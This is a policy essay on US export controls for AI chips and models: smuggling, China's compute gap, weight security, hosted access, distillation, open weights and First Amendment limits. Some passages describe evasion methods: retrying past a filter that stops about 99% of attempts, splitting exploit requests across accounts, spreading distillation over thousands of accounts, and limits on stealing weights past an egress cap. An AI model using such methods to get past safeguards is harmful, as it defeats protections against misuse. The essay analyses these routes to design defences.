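More inspectors would probably be the cheapest way to reduce smuggling, and they would place almost no burden on honest buyers. The main objection is that they can enforce only existing rules. An inspector who visited the Malaysian data center before November 2026 would have found 5,000 H200s in their racks but no violation to report. Inspectors also take time to train and need the host country's permission to work there. But every other proposal depends on them, because somebody has to act on an overdue location check or a suspicious customer record.

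### Is China short of computing power because of the controls?

Supporters of the controls point out that China has far less AI computing power than the United States, and the evidence for this is strong. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while American companies had put about 20 million on the world market. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

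It is less certain how much of the shortage the controls caused. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and a few other restricted destinations had been providing 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. If China had bought a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents, it would have had 4 million from American companies alone, about twice its actual total from all sources. This estimate is crude, because the 20 million includes chips that Google and Amazon keep for themselves, and Nvidia would have had to sell fewer chips to other customers to supply China. But it suggests the controls have had a large effect.

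The Chinese government caused part of the shortage in 2026 by holding back H200s that Washington had approved. Even this may be an indirect effect of the controls, because Chinese officials might have been less eager to promote domestic chips if they had never lost access to American ones.

Restricted chips also reach China despite the controls. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there, but the total comes from their firm's private data, so outsiders can't check it. China's trade statistics show 75 times as much in imports of Taiwan-made servers, by value, as Taiwan's records show going to China. Most of that gap could come from differences in how customs offices record shipments. It is harder to explain why servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is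 about the price of a server with eight advanced AI chips and far more than that of an ordinary one.

Despite the shortage, Chinese models were only about eight months behind the American frontier in CAISI's April assessment. Critics can fairly ask what the controls have achieved if a tenfold difference in computing power produces such a small lead. The lead is small partly because Chinese laboratories learn from American models and published research. Computing power also determines how many people or agents can use a model at once, which a comparison of the best models doesn't measure.

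### Have the controls helped Huawei?

Critics say the controls gave Huawei a protected market and a reason to catch up. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives the example of a Huawei phone that went on sale in 2023 with a 7-nanometer processor made in China. American controls on chipmaking equipment were supposed to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometers (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). CSIS also faults BIS for underestimating how far Chinese companies could get by using large numbers of weaker chips.

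The phone shows that China could make an advanced chip, but not that it could make enough of them. The Institute for Progress estimates Huawei's 2026 AI chip output at only 1% to 2% of the American supply. Huawei also got some of its AI processors from TSMC through a front company, so its earlier progress came partly from evading export controls.

China was promoting its own chip industry years before the US controls of October 2022, and Huawei announced its first Ascend AI processors in 2018. The controls probably increased demand for Ascend, since Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia had fewer alternatives to it. Whether this helps China overall depends on the controls on chipmaking equipment. As long as those keep Huawei's output low, restricting Nvidia leaves China with fewer chips. If Chinese factories learn to produce in volume, the same restriction will mostly transfer sales from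 Nvidia to Huawei.

### Lost sales and strained alliances

When the government required a license for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. Its total revenue that quarter still rose 69% from a year earlier. As long as other customers want every advanced chip that TSMC can make, chip companies can replace most lost Chinese sales with sales to those customers. The H20 was an exception because few others wanted it.

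Suppliers without Nvidia's other customers have done worse. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that American suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to the market when their Chinese customers came under export controls, for a combined loss of $130 billion. They also found that these suppliers later had lower revenue and fewer employees. The study covers many kinds of goods, so its results apply more to export controls in general than to AI chips.

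American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that questions remain about whether wider controls will work in the long term. Nvidia's strongest argument that they won't is that Chinese programmers who learn Huawei's software won't return to Nvidia's. That is plausible, but Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that the Chinese government would have pushed programmers toward Chinese chips even without the controls.

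The evidence on alliances favors targeted controls. Countries that had done nothing to help China objected to the Diffusion Rule's caps, and the Trump administration cited the damage to diplomatic relations when it dropped the rule. Malaysia has also objected to the November rule, but it is investigating alleged re-exports and has told its data centers to comply. It has a lot to lose, since data centers have brought it nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Three weeks after the rule was announced, it is too early to know whether Malaysia will keep cooperating.

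## How could controls on AI models be targeted?

A control on a model could be narrower than any of the chip rules. For example, it could withhold one skill, such as writing working attacks on software, from one group of users. Whether this is possible depends mostly on who holds the weights, because only a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change what each customer gets.

### Closed weights

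Developers rarely send a frontier model's weights to anyone except the cloud companies that run it for them, so requiring a license to transfer weights would affect few transactions. This requirement would have a firmer legal basis than the June order, because weights are the most obvious candidate for "technology" under the EAR. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for the weights of closed models above a computing threshold. A narrower rule would cover models that do well on a test of exploit development, along with their fine-tuned and compressed copies, and would exempt allied data centers that meet a security standard. The Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act, a bill that American Action Forum describes, would remove any doubt about the legal basis by letting BIS control exports of "covered AI systems".

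Licensing doesn't prevent the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security. The highest level should withstand attacks by the most capable governments.

One useful defense against the theft of model weights is to cap outgoing data, because the weights are so large. Suppose a million users each receive 10,000 tokens a day from a model. At about four bytes a token, that is 40 gigabytes of text a day. The weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1,600 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A thief who kept the increase in outgoing traffic to 1% would need about 11 years to copy them. A developer can therefore set the cap at a level that customers never notice, though it won't stop an employee who carries the weights out on a disk.

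BIS has no easy way to require such measures. It can attach security conditions to an export license, but a developer that keeps its weights in the United States never applies for one. Congress could set a minimum standard, or the government could require one in its contracts with developers. Lawfare similarly argues that federal procurement can impose a licensing mandate even though the June 2 executive order disclaims one.

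### Foreign employees

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who generally favors strict controls on chips for China, called the June order's deemed-export controls "just absurd", according to *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe. The think tank MacroPolo found that, in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had done their undergraduate degrees in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those from China have since become permanent residents or citizens, whom the deemed export rule doesn't affect, but a developer that had to remove the rest would lose people it could hardly replace.

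Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recommends technology control plans, which universities, national laboratories and defense contractors already use. Under these plans, the employer screens and trains staff, logs what they do and audits the logs. For AI developers, the plan should distinguish between using a model and copying it. Hundreds of researchers may need to run experiments on an unreleased model, while only a few engineers need to be able to move its weights. A narrow rule would require licenses for those engineers and leave the researchers to the company's plan.

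The logs matter because internal models often lack the safeguards that developers add before release, so employees can get answers that customers cannot.

### Hosted access

A developer can adjust hosted access by customer, country and subject. Even some opponents of export controls favor this approach. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning controls that don't achieve their aims, but says the firms that provide access are often in the best position to deal with abuse. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* also argues that the debate has focused too much on chips and too little on cloud services, identity systems and monitoring.

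The most ambitious controls would apply to a model's individual answers. Just Security argues that existing law already controls them, and Rozenshtein raised the same possibility about Fable. On this reading, the company that runs the model would be the exporter, and it could owe civil penalties even if a user had used deception to get the answer. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, and every model produced information likely to fall under the arms export rules in at least one category. Nobody tested the answers by building the items, so some may have been wrong.

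Enforcing export controls on every chatbot answer would be impractical. An expert can take hours to decide whether a technical document needs a license, and the result depends on who receives it. Sharing it with a Canadian in Canada may not require a license, while sharing it with a South African in the United States may trigger the deemed export rule. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, and the user's identity is often unknown. Just Security therefore recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones for the rest.

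Developers already have most of the tools needed to target controls. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organizations for a government identity document before they can use some of its strongest models through its API, and each document can verify only one organization every 90 days. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned from China or other places it doesn't support. A rule could require these checks for exploit development but not for ordinary uses such as help with a spreadsheet.

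The weak point is the filter that separates the two. Anthropic reported that its improved filter stopped roughly 99% of attempts. At that rate, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt is independent. So the developer also has to notice repeated attempts and close the account.

### Distillation

Limiting how many questions each customer can ask does little to prevent distillation when the questions are spread across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, and a busy software company could easily send that many requests in a day. Developers therefore have to find groups of accounts that belong together, for example because they share payment details or ask suspiciously similar questions. They can also show users less of what a model produces. OpenAI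 has hidden its reasoning models' full working since 2024, partly to stop competitors from copying it.

A laboratory that loses its accounts with one developer can open new ones with another, so developers gain from sharing what they find. They may hesitate because they are competitors and because sharing customer data invites antitrust and privacy complaints. Banks had a similar problem with money laundering, and section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects them from liability when they share their suspicions with each other. Congress could give AI developers the same protection for sharing account identifiers and query patterns, but not prices or product plans.

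Penalties are harder to target. A Beijing laboratory that breaks an American company's terms of service has little to fear from an American court. Putting it on the Entity List would block shipments of chips, but hosted access may not count as an export, so the listing wouldn't clearly prohibit the laboratory from using American models through an account. BIS could state in the listing that it covers hosted models, if it has the legal power. BIS would also need better evidence than a developer's accusation against a competitor.

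### Open weights

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Most software and technology is also no longer subject to the EAR once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (15 C.F.R. § 734.7). *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the AI Diffusion Rule followed the same principle. A developer that needed a license to send a model to a company in Shanghai could have avoided the requirement by publishing the model.

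BIS could narrow the exemption, as it has for encryption. Programmers who published encryption source code long had to email the web address to BIS and the NSA, and BIS dropped this requirement for standard encryption in 2021. A similar rule for the most capable models could require notice 30 days before publication, so that the government could test a model before deciding whether to restrict its release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach in which a developer's freedom to publish depends on a risk assessment.

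Developers can sometimes remove a dangerous skill before they release a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts related to biological weapons out of models' training data. The resulting models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject, though they could still use such information when a user supplied it. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because a model that can repair software has learned much of what an attacker needs.

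Once a model has been published, access can be limited only through the other things a user needs. Running a very large model takes a dozen or more advanced chips. The government can restrict these chips, but a customer can rent that many without a license. Cloud companies can refuse to run a published model for suspicious customers, and the developer can withhold later versions. These measures don't hinder a Chinese company that already has its own chips.

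American rules have even less effect on foreign open models. The US government cannot recall Kimi K3's weights, for example. According to Lawfare, US officials considered sanctions and making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes the expected Entity List additions as a way to protect investment in American frontier models, which is a commercial aim. Preventing an American bank from running Kimi K3 would not stop the Chinese military from using it.

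Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. An August 2026 Just Security article argues that shutting down American open models would mainly shift users worldwide to Chinese ones. An earlier Just Security article argues that customer checks would destroy what makes these models open, and recommends deciding model by model. Both articles make good arguments against a general ban, but neither shows that every open model should be exempt from review. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also calls a ban a terrible idea, but says developers should still reduce foreseeable risks before release.

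### Are model weights speech?

If publishing weights is speech, requiring a license to publish them would be a *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. American courts rarely uphold prior restraints.

The encryption cases of the 1990s are the nearest precedent. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program, and the State Department said he needed an arms export license to publish it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The government had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and courts couldn't review the result. Much of this is still true of BIS's rules.

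The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before that panel ruled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were lawful. The cases established fairly well that source code can be speech, but left open whether the government can require a license to export it.

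The government has a stronger First Amendment case for controlling model weights than source code, because people can't read weights to learn the author's opinion. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet they treat limits on open release or API access as a prior restraint. Lawfare published an opposing argument that language models are "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the government little room to regulate open models.

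The comparison with machine instructions seems to fit the weights themselves better. But people publish weights partly so that others can study them, and a court could protect that activity without deciding that the weights are speech.

Hosted access raises a different First Amendment question, because customers receive text. Salib argues in a law review article that a chatbot's answers aren't protected speech as such, since they express neither the developer's thoughts nor the user's, but that rules on listening to them still get some scrutiny. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on Americans' right to receive ideas from any source. If Barthold is right, the listener's location matters a great deal, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad have no First Amendment rights. A control limited to users in China is therefore much safer legally than one that also takes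 a model away from Americans.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide quickly, and if it wants to ban a film, it must go to court and prove its case. The court must then rule promptly. For model weights, BIS might have 30 days to approve a release or ask a judge to stop it. Even if courts decided that weights aren't speech, these protections would still improve the system by sparing developers open-ended delays.

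### Who decides, and how?

The table compares four ways of deciding who may use a model.

| Method | Speed | Who knows the criteria | How to contest a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private letter | Hours | Officials, and perhaps the recipient | Negotiate, or sue with poor odds |
| Voluntary review with approved users | Days to weeks | Officials and selected companies | Refuse, and risk a letter |
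| Public rule | Weeks to months | Everyone | Comment, or apply for a license |
| Statute with standards, deadlines and appeal | Months or years to pass, then days or weeks per case | Everyone, apart from classified details | Appeal to a court |

A letter is justifiable in an emergency, but it shouldn't last long. The June letter may have covered every foreigner partly because officials had no other tool. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that they wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, but no law let them order this directly. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things, and emergency sanctions powers require a threat from abroad. Export law was available immediately, but it sorts people by nationality, so the letter cut off a French expert defending a hospital and didn't apply to American criminals.

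Voluntary review has the opposite problem, because it is unclear what is voluntary. Even before the June letter, the White House had told Anthropic not to give more organizations access to Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that Anthropic could theoretically have ignored the request, and quotes Dean Ball describing "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organizations that the White House had approved, according to Steptoe. The list was secret and no one could apply to join it. OpenAI said this arrangement shouldn't become the "long-term default".

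Releasing a model to approved users first is still a good idea for hacking skills, because it gives defenders a head start. Mowshowitz adds that defenders need a better model than the attackers have. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz accepts that requiring government permission for releases could be right if officials implement it well. Good implementation would require published criteria for approved users, an application form and a fixed end date. Officials would also need to say whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested several models.

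A public rule would show every developer what worries the government. Mayer Brown suggests that after BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could use the 0Y521 series, the temporary part of the control list that once covered satellite image software.

Only a statute can give developers a real right of appeal, because ECRA exempts BIS from most of the usual court challenges. The deadlines would have to be short, since the June restrictions lasted 18 days. When Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, it sent challenges straight to an appeals court, and the courts still took about nine months to resolve them. To be useful, an appeal would need a judge to examine the classified evidence within a week or two.

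### Amodei's proposals and the large firms

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, undergo outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

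This would fill the gap that Christakis describes, since the rules would apply to a dangerous model regardless of who uses it. It wouldn't replace export controls, because the government may still want to keep a model from a foreign army even if it is safe enough to sell in the United States.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. People outside the administration share this suspicion. Masnick (2026) points out that Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, declined to sign the industry letter defending them, and accuses the company of opposing everything that makes such models good. The law professor Nita Farahany reports a similar concern that some calls for regulation protect profitable business models more than the public.

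The objection that controls would favor large companies is strongest for rules with a fixed cost. Anthropic could easily afford a $5 million security review, but the same review could bankrupt a company with 30 employees. Approved-user lists also favor large customers, because officials have heard of them. But Amodei's motives don't determine whether the plan is good, and Congress could reduce the advantage to large companies. It could exempt developers whose models are well behind those of the largest firms, have the government pay for testing, and require officials to accept applications from small organizations.

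### Redrafting the June order

Suppose BIS had wanted to restrict only what officials said they feared in June. A public rule might have had these terms:

- It covers any hosted model that, without its safeguards, is clearly better at developing exploits than the best model anyone can download.
- The provider needs a license to offer that ability to anyone who is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or who works for a company headquartered in one.
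- The provider must presume that an unverified customer belongs to that group.
- The model's other abilities are not restricted.
- The rule expires after 90 days unless BIS repeats the test and renews it.

The presumption resembles the one BIS uses for foundries. It avoids directly banning use by Americans, which export law probably can't do. BIS would still need authority over hosted access, either through the Remote Access Security Act or by changing its own definitions.

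| User | June 12 order | Redrafted rule |
|---|---|---|
| American with an ordinary account | Not barred, but lost access in the shutdown | Keeps the model; must verify to develop exploits |
| Legion LegalTech's employees in Canada | Barred | Keep the model; don't need exploits |
| Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish maintainer of curl | Barred | Full access once verified |
| Chinese citizen working at Anthropic on a visa | Barred at first | Keeps access under the company's control plan |
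| Security team at a hospital in Iraq, a D:5 country | Barred | Keeps the model if Anthropic offers it there; needs a license for exploits |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Barred | No exploit development without a license |

Before issuing the rule, BIS would need results from tests that compare the model with its rivals under the same conditions, including the same tools and number of attempts. That comparison was apparently missing in June. Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some officials later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* reports that the security experts who wrote to the administration also called Anthropic's models "not uniquely good" at finding flaws.

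BIS would also have to define "clearly better" with a number. If each task is scored pass or fail, chance alone could easily produce a 10-point gap between two models on a benchmark of 41 tasks, like the one CAISI used for Kimi K3, but would rarely produce a 20-point gap. A required margin of 20 points would therefore be reasonable, and the leading American models' 44-point lead over Kimi K3 would have exceeded it. BIS would also need evidence about the safeguards, including how often testers got past them and how much skill that took, and an estimate of how many defenders the rule would delay.

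BIS could publish nearly all of this. The public version would name the covered models and give the margin, the testing method, the expiry date and the rules for verification, so a developer could work out in advance whether its next model would be covered. Afterwards, BIS could report how many licenses it had granted and refused. It would withhold the test problems, unpatched flaws and any intelligence about particular buyers.

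Officials would probably object that the redraft depends on the filters that had just failed. This is a serious problem for the first few days. A letter could cover that period by suspending the whole model for unverified customers until a new filter passed a test, while verified hospitals, banks and programmers kept their access. Anthropic would have needed a verification system ready before June 12, which is a good reason to require one in advance.

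A determined adversary could still get access by setting up a front company in Canada or paying an employee of a verified firm. If one verified organization in a thousand leaked access each year, a list of 100 defenders would have about a 10% chance of at least one leak in a year, and a list of 1,000 about 63%. An attacker could also divide the work into requests that each look harmless, such as using one account to ask for an explanation of a crash and another to ask for a test program.

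The adversary could also wait. Irregular's tests of Kimi K3 suggest that open models are about half a year behind. If that gap holds, BIS might find at its second or third renewal that an open model had come within 20 points of the restricted model, and the rule would lapse.
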